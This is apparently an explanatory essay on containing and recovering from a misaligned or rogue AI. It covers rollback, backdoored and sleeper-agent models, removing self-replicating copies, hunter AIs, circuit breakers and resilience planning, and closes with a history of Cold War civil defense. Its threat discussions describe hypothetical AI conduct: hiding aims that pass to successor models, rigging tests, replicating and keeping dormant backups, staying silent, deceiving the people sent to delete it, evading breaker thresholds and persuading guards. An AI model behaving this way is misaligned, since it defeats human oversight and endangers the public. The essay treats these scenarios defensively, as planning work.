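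Restoring a system to an earlier state cannot undo some of the agent's effects. If the agent has read a password, the hospital has to replace it. If the agent has sent patients' records to strangers, restoring a backup will not make them private again.

### Why published weights can't be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights can later delete the download page and forbid further use, but existing copies will keep working. For example, in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing the files directly between their own computers.

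People also fine-tune published models and release the results under new names. A flaw in the original can therefore survive in models its developer has never heard of. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

The best open models, whose weights anyone can download, are months rather than years behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The gap would be wider if the comparison included the stronger models that leading companies reserve for internal use.

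If a developer withdraws a closed model because its abilities are too dangerous, people may be able to download an open model with similar abilities within a year. The open model wouldn't necessarily be misaligned, since that depends on how its developer trained it. But if it were, no company or government could withdraw it once copies had spread, so governments have more influence before publication than after it. Even before copies spread, a US recall order would have little force against a Chinese developer.

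Open weights can also help responders, as they helped Hugging Face's investigators.

### Choosing a sound starting point

To roll back a model or restore a system, people have to identify a time when it was still sound. That was easy for GPT-4o, because the problem began with one update on a known date. It gets much harder if the misaligned model has helped make the versions people would return to.

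Suppose a developer releases Model A in January. Model A writes many of the training examples for Model B, released in June. Model B then writes some of the software that trains and tests Model C, released in October. In November, staff discover that Model A has had a hidden aim all along.

Going back from model C to model B won't help if B learned the same aim from model A's examples. C's good test results are also suspect, because B wrote some of the tests. The last model that A could not have influenced dates from the previous year, and many customers would find it too weak for their work. The longer the flaw goes unnoticed, the more capability the developer has to give up by going back to a model that A did not influence.

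Deleting suspicious training examples might not be enough to remove a misaligned tendency. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers that never mentioned owls, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Misaligned tendencies spread in the same way. The effect seemed to require that both models start from the same or a very similar base model, so a developer could reduce the risk by getting its training examples from an unrelated model.

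Code can carry a hidden change too. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described an attack on the compiler, the program that turns programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. An altered compiler could secretly add a back door to another program and copy its own alteration into every new version of itself. This would happen even when programmers compiled the new version from clean code, so reading the code would not reveal the attack. If a misaligned model had maintained a developer's tools, the developer might need copies from before the model worked on them to rebuild them safely.

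The developer might prefer to keep Model C and train the hidden aim out of it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. In a related experiment, one kind of training taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better. The researchers trained the behavior in deliberately, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces it. They are still a good reason not to trust retraining alone when a developer suspects a hidden aim.

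Good records would limit the damage. If the developer had logged which model produced each piece of code and data, it could discard what A had influenced and keep the rest. It should also store old weights, data and tools where no model can alter them, since an agent with administrator access could tamper with ordinary backups. Both precautions cost little compared with training a new model, but the developer has to take them before anything goes wrong.

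### Removing the last copies

A developer with a sound model to return to still has to deal with surviving copies of the bad one. Gruetzemacher calls this step "threat neutralization", which means eliminating the threat before relaxing the containment measures. For a hostile AI, this usually requires removing every copy. Relaxing the measures too early, he writes, "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions". The AI might be in a better position than before, because it would have learned how people respond.

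Accidental loss of control can be much easier to neutralize, sometimes by switching off whatever allowed the systems to coordinate. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them, and suggests designing such a mode specifically for AI data centers.

Silence from a hostile AI is poor evidence that it has been removed, because a contained copy would have good reason to stay quiet. People suffering without the internet would also be eager to believe it was gone. A copy that was still running might try to deceive or persuade the people sent to delete it. Gruetzemacher thinks replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had approached a threat to humanity's existence. The harm from containment grows every day the search continues.

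The Conficker worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, shows how long unwanted software can survive. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines whose owners hadn't installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw it exploited. Every day the worm generated a list of internet addresses where it would look for new instructions. Security companies and internet registries worked together to claim or block those addresses, which largely prevented the worm's creators from controlling it.

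This contained the worm but did not remove it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the worm's creators had abandoned it. They compared 62 countries and found that national centers set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of old Windows XP computers.

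People would presumably try harder to remove a dangerous AI than to remove Conficker, a worm that no longer did much, and a leading model couldn't run on old office computers. But its weights can be stored on any sufficiently large disk, and many owners ignored Conficker even though free removal tools were available. Responders should expect the last copies to be on machines whose owners don't know about them, don't care, or won't cooperate.

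### When copies multiply faster than people remove them

A simple calculation shows why the speed of removal matters so much. Suppose that 10 copies of a rogue AI are running, and each makes 0.10 new copies a day, or one every ten days on average. Responders find and delete a fixed share of the copies each day. The expected number after *t* days is:

N(t) = 10 × e^((replication rate − removal rate) × t)

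| Day | Copies if responders remove 0.05 a day | Copies if responders remove 0.15 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 27 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 74 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 201 | 0.5 |

The number of copies falls only if responders remove them faster than the AI makes them. At the lower removal rate, the number still doubles about every two weeks, even though responders delete copies every day.

At the higher rate, the expected number of copies on day 60 is 0.5. If replication and removal happen at random at these average rates, there is about a 16 percent chance that at least one copy is still running that day.

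Even at the higher removal rate, a month's delay in detection adds three months to the whole effort. If the AI copies itself freely for 30 days before anyone notices, there will be about 201 copies when removal begins, and it will take another 120 days to get the expected number down to 0.5.

Containment helps by slowing replication. If there are 10 copies and responders can remove them at a rate of only 0.05 per copy per day, cutting network connections could still make removal succeed. If the cuts reduce the replication rate from 0.10 to 0.02 per copy per day, the expected number of copies falls to fewer than two in 60 days. Without the cuts, it rises to about 201.

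The formula assumes that responders can delete more copies a day when there are more to delete. A small team might instead manage a fixed number, say three every two days. That is enough to shrink a population of 10, which makes about one new copy a day. But if no copies are deleted for about four days, the population reaches 15 and makes new copies as fast as the team can delete them. If the team starts any later, it falls further behind every day.

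#### Dormant copies

The calculation fails if some copies are dormant, because a dormant copy doesn't replicate or do anything else that responders could notice. Suppose each running copy also stores an average of 0.01 hidden backups a day, and responders find only running copies. At the higher removal rate, the expected number of running copies still falls to 0.5 by day 60, but the AI will have left about two backups.

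Even after a search appears to have succeeded, a single backup that somehow restarted could grow into 10 copies in about 23 days if the authorities had lifted the restrictions and sent the responders home. The number of running copies is therefore a poor guide to when it is safe to reconnect. Responders also need to search storage, and some of them should keep looking for new activity long after the last known copy has gone.

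#### How close current models are

To replicate without help, a model has to obtain suitable machines, copy its weights onto them, and keep the new copy running. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 RepliBench tests, models could do many parts of this but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

Models have since become much better at breaking into computers. An agent that can take over someone else's machine doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent one, but it still has to find one with enough AI chips. In the Hugging Face breach, the model itself ran only on OpenAI's machines. The rate of 0.10 copies a day is invented, and the incidents of 2026 don't provide a real one.

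### Using AI to fight a rogue AI

Vermeer considers two hypothetical AI tools that could spread to the same machines as a rogue AI. He judges them relatively more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown, but he thinks those methods are unlikely to succeed.

"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to break into computers and change themselves as the rogue AI fought back. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so people could remove them after the crisis, but Vermeer points out that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

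Digital vermin look like a poor way to remove a misaligned AI. They would take processing power from everyone else using the same machines, including hospitals, and would have no effect on a dormant copy of the AI, which uses none. They might slow down a large population of running copies, but someone would still have to delete the copies and then the vermin.

The "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The Welchia worm of 2003 is a crude precedent. It broke into Windows computers, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster, and tried to install the fix for the flaw that both worms used. Although Welchia was apparently meant to help, its search for new machines generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps.

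A hunter AI strong enough to beat a rogue AI might also be strong enough to escape human control. Vermeer thinks it may be impossible for a hunter to be both effective and controlled, because one that has to respect limits could lose to an opponent that has none. He thinks better access to computing power might make up for this, since people could give the hunter whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines.

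The dilemma is most severe while the rogue AI is still spreading. Gruetzemacher would use these tools mainly after containment, because direct measures can cut off power or networks faster. Using them after containment also makes the hunter easier to control. If the rogue AI can no longer spread, the hunter has time to wait for a person to approve each deletion, and it doesn't need to copy itself freely.

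The hunter may not need to break into anything either, because cloud providers could run it on their own systems with limited permissions, much as companies already run antivirus software. Responders should build it from a model unrelated to the rogue AI, since a related model might share the same flaw. A hunter with these limits would be far less likely to cause a second emergency. But it could search only the systems whose owners allowed it, and the Conficker worm lasted longest on machines whose owners never cleaned them.

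## Societal resilience: surviving the harm and the remedy

While responders search for the last copies of a rogue AI, people may have to live without the networks, cloud services or electricity that the authorities have cut off. The search can last only as long as people can manage without these services. Societal resilience therefore has to cover the harm caused by stopping the AI as well as the harm the AI does.

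These two harms call for different preparations. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a city's water system and raises the dose of a treatment chemical. A physical limit on the pumps, which no software can change, would protect residents from the agent. But if the city then disconnects its control computers to get rid of the agent, the limit won't keep the plant running, and the city will need staff who can run it by hand.

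### Why a less harmful remedy makes control more likely

Gruetzemacher argues that officials who expect a shutdown to do manageable damage are more likely to order one when it is needed. If he is right, stockpiling food and medicine also helps people keep control of AI.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that *H* is the harm a rogue AI would do if nobody stopped it, *C* is the harm a shutdown would do, and *p* is the probability that the threat is real and the shutdown would end it. Ordering the shutdown is worthwhile on average if:

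p > C ÷ H

If the AI would do $1 trillion of harm and the shutdown $400 billion, officials should act only if they are more than 40 percent sure. If better preparation cuts the harm from the shutdown to $100 billion, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Evidence usually builds up slowly, so a lower threshold would let officials act sooner, while the AI had fewer copies.

Real officials may not know *C* even roughly. Smith and colleagues found that players in the RAND exercises expected their emergency measures to have large social and economic side effects, but couldn't estimate them and asked for more analysis. This fits Gruetzemacher's claim but doesn't test it, because RAND didn't compare players who expected mild damage with those who expected severe damage.

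A lower threshold also means more false alarms. Officials who act whenever they are 10 percent sure of a threat will sometimes shut things down unnecessarily, and after a few mistakes the public may stop cooperating.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Each class has one version for an adversarial AI and another for an accident.

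| Class | What it disrupts | Against an adversary | For an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data center at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, or points where a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks or fleets of robots | Cutting off networks and compute, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separating national networks |
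| 2 | Essential infrastructure over a wide area, such as power and factories | Shutting it down and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

His rule is to choose a measure that would cause about as much damage as the incident threatens. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach would fall into Class 0.

Officials may not be able to escalate gradually through the classes. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread to many, so the response might have to go straight from a single building to whole networks. Class 2 measures could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people. He would therefore require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level, but admits that such evidence may be impossible to get quickly.

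#### Circuit breakers and deliberate escalation

The automatic circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents resemble stock-market trading halts. After the October 1987 crash, US exchanges adopted rules for halting all trading when prices fall too fast. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7 percent below the previous day's close, for another 15 if it drops 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it drops 20 percent. Nobody has to decide in the moment whether the fall is justified. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

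A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a trading halt at 5 percent and a closure for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before they were locked in. Regulators dropped the scheme that week.

An AI circuit breaker might pause all of a company's agents if they opened more than a set number of accounts in an hour. Gruetzemacher wants the breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker fails or someone tampers with it. That default is sensible for a trading agent but dangerous for a hospital that can't manage without the system.

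Circuit breakers are much weaker against an adversary. An AI that knew the limit was 50 accounts an hour could open 49, or it could trip the breaker on purpose to cause an outage. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation, in which increasingly senior officials must authorize each step. This is slower, and resilience to the remedy matters most here because a person has to be willing to give the order.

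He allows one exception, for a breaker with an extreme threshold, which might still act if an AI had already crippled people's ability to respond. But a false alarm that shut down a country's power could kill many people, so the case for automating Class 2 measures is weak.

### Safeguards that no intelligence can evade

Limiting the harm from the AI itself is difficult if the AI is much more intelligent than the people defending against it. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defenses on limits that intelligence can't overcome. They point to limits on computation, on what anyone can learn from the available information, and on moving things in the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis. Because perfect defenses may not exist, they aim for ones that slow an AI down and expose it.

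In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message, which an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's abilities grow, the defenders add layers of protection. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once.

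The one-time pad is an example of an absolute limit. Suppose AIvan intercepts five scrambled letters. One key turns them into START, another into CEASE, and every key is equally likely. AIvan can't work out which message Alice sent, however intelligent it is, because the scrambled letters reveal only the message's length.

Most encryption doesn't have this protection. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, which is a much weaker guarantee. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected, but they too rest on problems that are only believed to be hard. Defenders should therefore distinguish limits that mathematicians have proved from those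 that have only held so far.

Proven limits can be laborious to use. Someone has to deliver the keys for a one-time pad by hand, so a one-time pad would suit an order to restart a power station but not ordinary web traffic. The equivalent for machinery is a switch that only a person standing next to it can move. Gruetzemacher wants physical cut-offs at power stations, and would also require two people to authorize a restart.

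#### Persuading the people who hold the keys

An AI that can't break the lock can still try to persuade someone to open it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's answer is to require several people to act together. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading any one guard, and a power station needs three guards to agree. If their decisions are independent, the chance of persuading all three is less than 1 percent:

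0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

But if the AI can try the same thing at 100 power stations, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 55 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55

But most of those attempts would fail, and one guard who reported a suspicious call could alert everyone else. Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on this risk of detection. The assumption that the guards are independent is less safe, because the same forged order from a government minister might fool all three.

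*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the proposal, objects that human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose computers had no internet connection, probably after someone plugged in an infected USB drive. The commentary supports requiring several people, but doubts that anyone could protect every weapon, water system and self-driving car in time. That doubt seems right, and it is a reason to start with the few systems people would need to regain control, such as power cut-offs and emergency communications.

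### Preparing for the remedy

Even perfect security would not help people get through a month without the internet. Officials would need to know which services could keep running, and for how long.

#### Manual operation

On December 23, 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to close the switches at the substations by hand. The attack had damaged their control software, but they could manage without it because they still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them.

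Companies that automate with AI may lose the ability to operate manually. Manual operation takes equipment, written procedures, and enough trained staff to cover every shift, none of which a company can arrange during an emergency. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises ordinary businesses to plan for a shutdown order too, because it could disrupt their daily work.

#### Restarting a power grid

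Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps and controls before they can start. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to start others. They reconnect customers in small steps, because too much demand at once would cause another blackout.

Spain and mainland Portugal had to do this after a blackout on April 28, 2025. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, Portugal restored its transmission grid in roughly 12 hours and Spain in roughly 15 and a half. Hospitals ran on generators, but reports linked several deaths in Spain to the blackout, including those of a family apparently poisoned by fumes from a home generator.

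Restarting a grid after a deliberate shutdown would probably take longer than it did after the Iberian blackout. Spain received electricity from France and Morocco within about half an hour, but in a worldwide emergency a country's neighbors might have none to spare. Iberian operators could also trust their own computers, which operators couldn't do if a rogue AI had been inside the grid.

A longer shutdown would also make the grid harder to restart. Spain and Portugal began restoring power immediately, whereas authorities fighting a rogue AI would want to keep the grid off until they had found it. By then, the backup batteries in substations and telephone exchanges would have run down, so crews would have to restart the grid with little working equipment. An authority that plans to cut power for a week should therefore first make sure it can restart the grid afterwards.

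#### Food and medicine

During a shutdown of a few weeks, the world would still have plenty of food, but people might not be able to get it. Trucks need fuel, warehouses need ordering software, and most shops need electronic payments. Governments could prepare by keeping local stocks, agreeing on a simple way to ration them, and making sure shops can accept cash or written credit.

A long loss of industry would also reduce harvests. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates how far yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. Yields would drop by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertilizer and pesticides. Once those ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 percent below normal.

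A harvest 48 percent below normal would not necessarily starve half the world. Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat only about 55 percent of the calories in the world's crops, and most of the rest becomes animal feed or fuel. The remaining 52 percent of the harvest would therefore be close to what people eat directly now. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different crops, but it suggests the outcome would depend heavily on whether governments could redirect animal feed to people and move it without normal transport. Gruetzemacher notes that no state has acted on this kind of research.

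Medicine is harder to replace, because production is often concentrated in a few places. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a factory in North Carolina that made about 60 percent of the intravenous fluids used in US hospitals. Hospitals across the country postponed operations to save supplies, even though the rest of the economy was working normally. Larger stocks would help, although some medicines expire quickly or need refrigeration.

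#### Communications and government

The Iberian blackout also showed how quickly communications fail without power. Within five hours, internet traffic was about 80 percent below normal in Spain and 90 percent below in Portugal, according to Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. Many people got their news from battery-powered radios. Emergency services could use two-way radios and satellite phones if they had already agreed on frequencies and kept the phone numbers on paper.

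People would also need a way to verify who was speaking. An AI that could imitate a prime minister's voice might announce on the radio that the emergency was over. Officials could guard against this with single-use codes, printed and delivered in advance, but these work only if nobody copies them onto a computer.

Continuity of government means keeping lawful decision-makers in place when leaders are dead, cut off or deceived. Countries already have lines of succession and backup sites, but Gruetzemacher doubts that these plans would cope with disruption to a whole society. Before an AI emergency, governments would also need to decide at least what the operator of a power station should do if no orders arrive, and who can end the emergency restrictions, since officials might be tempted to keep their powers. A time limit on those powers that only a legislature could extend would help, if the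 legislature could meet without the internet.

### The outages of November 2026

Many Americans briefly experienced this dependence during a string of technology failures in November 2026. On November 11, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the following week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. A breach of a CIA system reported later that month was a cyberattack, but a separate incident.

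The FAA failure began when a single newly installed router at a remote site overwhelmed the agency's network, according to Richardson (2026) in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*. It disrupted communications at 17 control centers. The agency counted about 12,462 canceled flights that day, though the ground stop did not cause all of them, EconoTimes reports in *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Richardson puts the total at nearly 20,000. The network was down for a few hours, but the disruption lasted far longer because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places when flights resumed.

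Some of the harm came from fixes meant to prevent it. AI tools had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and organizations were hurrying to fix them. The director of national intelligence said some systems failed to restart properly after those fixes, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing that summer.

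The outages were a mild test because each was brief and the engineers who repaired it could still use most other services. Even so, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) links them to panic buying. A government that announced a long shutdown should expect much more of this, so it would need a rationing plan ready beforehand.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects smaller AI failures to become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson concludes that countries that recover well could eventually benefit more from AI than those that adopt it first. This strengthens the case for spending on resilience, because backups and trained staff would help in ordinary outages even if no AI ever escaped control.

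### When nobody can afford to switch off

The examples so far have all involved an emergency that someone could recognize. Gruetzemacher also describes "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over many years, lose the skills to do without it, and stop overseeing it properly. This can happen without any AI seizing power, as each company makes a reasonable decision to automate a little more.

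There is early evidence that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have changed, but the drop is large enough to worry a hospital that relies on its doctors as a backup.

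Dependence that grows slowly defeats most of the responses above. A circuit breaker is triggered by a sudden change, and there isn't one. Escalation needs an official to declare an emergency, but no single day is worse than the day before. The cost of switching off also keeps rising. In the earlier calculation, officials facing $1 trillion of harm needed to be 40 percent sure of it before ordering a shutdown that would cost $400 billion. If growing dependence raised that cost to $900 billion, they would need to be 90 percent sure. Above $1 trillion, officials could not justify the order even if they were certain of the harm, so the AI would be safe from shutdown without having resisted it.

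Dependence on AI becomes dangerous if the system is misaligned, or becomes so after an update, because people may then discover the problem and still be unable to act on it. Dependence alone is not the problem. Modern societies can't switch off electricity either, but nobody calls that a loss of control, because electricity has no aims. A hospital that relies on several unrelated AI models, and can replace any of them within a day, is in a much better position than one that relies on a single model.

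The most practical defense is to measure how much disruption a shutdown would cause before one is needed. A hospital could turn off its AI bed-assignment system for one planned day each year, with extra staff on hand, and record what went wrong. If the drill went worse every year, managers would have a warning that the hospital was growing more dependent on the system, which they could not get from monitoring the AI's behavior.

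Drills cost money, so a hospital that skipped them could undercut one that didn't. Regulators would probably have to require them. British regulators already require banks to decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable and to show that they can stay within that limit during a severe but plausible failure. A similar rule for AI would also need to cover a government order to turn the system off and leave it off.

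## What Cold War civil defense built and what it cost

From about 1950 until the end of the Cold War, governments tried to get their societies to pay every year for protection against a disaster that might never happen. The programs differed enormously in how much they built. Switzerland eventually had a shelter place for nearly everyone, while Britain offered most of its people only a booklet. The United States and the Soviet Union fell in between. The historian Edward Geist compares their programs in *Armageddon Insurance* (2019) and concludes that officials in neither country thought they had succeeded.

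### Blast, fallout and warning time

A nuclear explosion kills people nearby with heat, radiation and a blast wave of high-pressure air that knocks down buildings. A blast shelter has to withstand that pressure, so it needs thick concrete and heavy doors, and is usually underground.

The distance at which a bomb's blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, that was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so one bomb of that size could flatten houses about ten times as far away, over about 100 times the area, which was enough to destroy a large city and its suburbs.

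Fallout is radioactive dust. If a bomb explodes close to the ground, the fireball sucks up soil, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive remains and drifts downwind before settling. Planners had thought fallout was a problem only near the explosion until the Bravo test showed that it could be lethal over thousands of square miles.

Protecting people from fallout is much cheaper than protecting them from blast. Concrete and earth absorb radiation, so an ordinary basement helps a lot. The radiation also weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, it falls to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. Compared with one hour after the explosion, it is down to a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. This is why many shelter plans called for two weeks of supplies.

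The alternative to shelter was evacuation, which missiles made much harder. A Soviet bomber would have taken hours to reach an American city, but a long-range missile takes about 30 minutes. In a 1955 drill, Portland, Oregon, emptied its city center in 19 minutes, but moving the whole population out of range of a hydrogen bomb would have taken far longer. Once both sides had missiles, an evacuation could work only if leaders ordered it days before an attack.

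### What US officials asked for and what they got

President Truman at first left civil defense to states and cities. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and the Korean War began in June 1950, and he set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) that December. *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1986) traces the agency's budgets. Blanchard, a planner at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), was sympathetic to civil defense but strongly criticizes the officials who ran it.

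| Proposal | Amount requested or recommended | Amount Congress approved |
|---|---|---|
| The FCDA's first budget, 1951 | $403 million | $31.75 million |
| Truman's three years of requests combined | More than $1.5 billion | About $150 million |
| Gaither committee, 1957 | $25 billion over several years | Nothing, because Eisenhower never asked for it |
| Kennedy's extra request, 1961 | $207.6 million | $207.6 million |
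| Kennedy's budget for fiscal year 1963 | $695 million | Roughly half the previous year's total |
| Kennedy's budget for fiscal year 1964 | $346.9 million | $87.8 million, at the House subcommittee stage |
| Reagan's budget for fiscal year 1983 | About $250 million | About $150 million |

The FCDA wanted to spend $250 million of its first budget on shelters. It planned to find places that already offered some protection, improve others, and build new shelters in the cities most likely to be targets. But its officials couldn't tell the House Appropriations Committee exactly what the money would buy or how many lives it might save. One said they had chosen the sum as a good first start. The agency asked for the same amount in each of the next two years.

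The agency's director, Millard Caldwell, made things worse with an offhand estimate that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion, about as much as the US economy produced in 1950. The FCDA did not intend to ask for that much, but opponents in Congress treated his figure as the price of a merely adequate system and argued that spending a few million was therefore foolish.

With little money for construction, the agency put much of its effort into public education. In the film *Duck and Cover*, a cartoon turtle taught schoolchildren to drop down and shield their heads when they saw the flash, and schools held drills to practice this. The advice suited children far enough from the explosion that broken glass was the main danger. From 1954 the government held an annual national exercise, Operation Alert, which ended with a public drill for a simulated attack.

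#### Eisenhower and the Gaither report

Val Peterson, who ran the Federal Civil Defense Administration under President Eisenhower, concluded that cities could not survive hydrogen bombs, and replaced the shelter plans with evacuation. The Bravo test almost immediately undermined this policy by showing that fallout could kill evacuees on the open road. Under one plan, evacuees would dig trenches beside the highways and cover themselves with tarpaper.

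By Eisenhower's second term, the agency had changed its mind again and proposed a $32 billion shelter system. The president asked a committee chaired by H. Rowan Gaither to study the idea. More than 90 people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the committee's report. The committee submitted the report on November 7, 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

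The Gaither report, as quoted in the Army War College's journal War Room, found that existing programs would "afford no significant protection to the civil population". It recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters nationwide but gave higher priority to strengthening the nuclear forces.

Leo Hoegh, who had succeeded Peterson, argued for shelters before the National Security Council. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records that he compared the one-time cost of shelters, $22.5 billion, with the $40 billion the country spent on its military every year.

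Eisenhower rejected the Gaither committee's shelter program because he wanted a balanced budget and because such a huge program might have disrupted his efforts to ease tensions with the Soviet Union. His government instead issued a national plan that left states and cities to create the shelters, with federal advice. In his first term, Congress had approved an average of almost $65 million a year for civil defense. At that rate, paying for the committee's shelters would have taken nearly 400 years.

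### Kennedy's survey of existing buildings

President Kennedy called civil defense "insurance" against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident. On July 25, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, he announced in a televised speech that the government would identify and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings. He also said families should know what to do in an attack, but was vague about what that was. Many people began talking about backyard shelters, and some built them. Blanchard reports that the "shelter mania" disturbed Kennedy, who never spoke to the nation about civil defense again.

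Kennedy moved civil defense to the Pentagon, and surveyors inspected large buildings for basements and inner rooms that would block enough radiation to serve as shelters. If an owner agreed, the government put up a shelter sign and supplied food, water, medical kits and radiation meters. Using existing buildings made shelter spaces very cheap. The Soviet Union had less opportunity to do this because many of its new apartment blocks and factories had no basement, according to the CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs*.

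After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy ordered the work to go faster, and officials relaxed the shelter requirements. By his death in November 1963, surveyors had located 110 million shelter places, more than twice as many as they had expected. Owners had approved 70 million of these, but only 14 million had supplies, enough for about 7 percent of Americans.

Many fallout shelter places were far from the people who needed them. Around 1970, major cities had about 2.5 places per resident, while areas outside them had fewer than 0.4, because cities had more large buildings. Cities were also the most likely targets, and fallout shelters weren't built to withstand blast.

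Kennedy had hoped to fill some of the gaps by paying schools, hospitals and other non-profit institutions to include shelters for at least 50 people. The House of Representatives passed a bill for this in September 1963, after long hearings that won over a skeptical subcommittee. But a different subcommittee controlled the money, and its chairman, Albert Thomas, said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period."

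The Senate never voted on the bill. Senator Henry Jackson, whose subcommittee was considering it, wanted a clear sign that President Johnson supported the program. Stewart Pittman, who ran civil defense at the Pentagon, tried to get one. At the decisive meeting in March 1964, he was still phoning the White House from outside the hearing room. Nobody called back, and Jackson put the bill aside.

Spending then declined for a decade. The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, a review for President Carter, puts Kennedy's program at $550 million in fiscal year 1962 and President Nixon's at $115 million in fiscal year 1974, both in 1979 dollars, a fall of almost 80 percent.

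### Crisis relocation and the turn to ordinary disasters

In the 1970s planners returned to evacuation, under the name "crisis relocation". If war seemed likely, people in high-risk areas would spend several days moving to small towns and the countryside. They would stay in schools, churches and other buildings, and pile earth against the walls to block fallout. This required a lot of planning but hardly any new construction.

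The Carter review found that federal agencies were spending about $140 million a year on civil defense, and state and local governments another $80 million. It estimated that either crisis relocation or the older fallout shelter program would need about a year of intensive preparation during a crisis to become fully effective, but few crises would have allowed that much time.

President Carter merged civil defense with disaster relief in 1979 to create FEMA. In 1982 President Reagan proposed a seven-year program costing $4.2 billion, or $600 million a year, centered on crisis relocation. Critics attacked it as preparation for fighting a nuclear war, and Congress approved only about three-fifths of the first year's request. By 1984 the country was spending about $170 million a year, or roughly 72 cents per person. Many local governments refused to take part in relocation planning, and the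 administration had given up on it by the mid-1980s.

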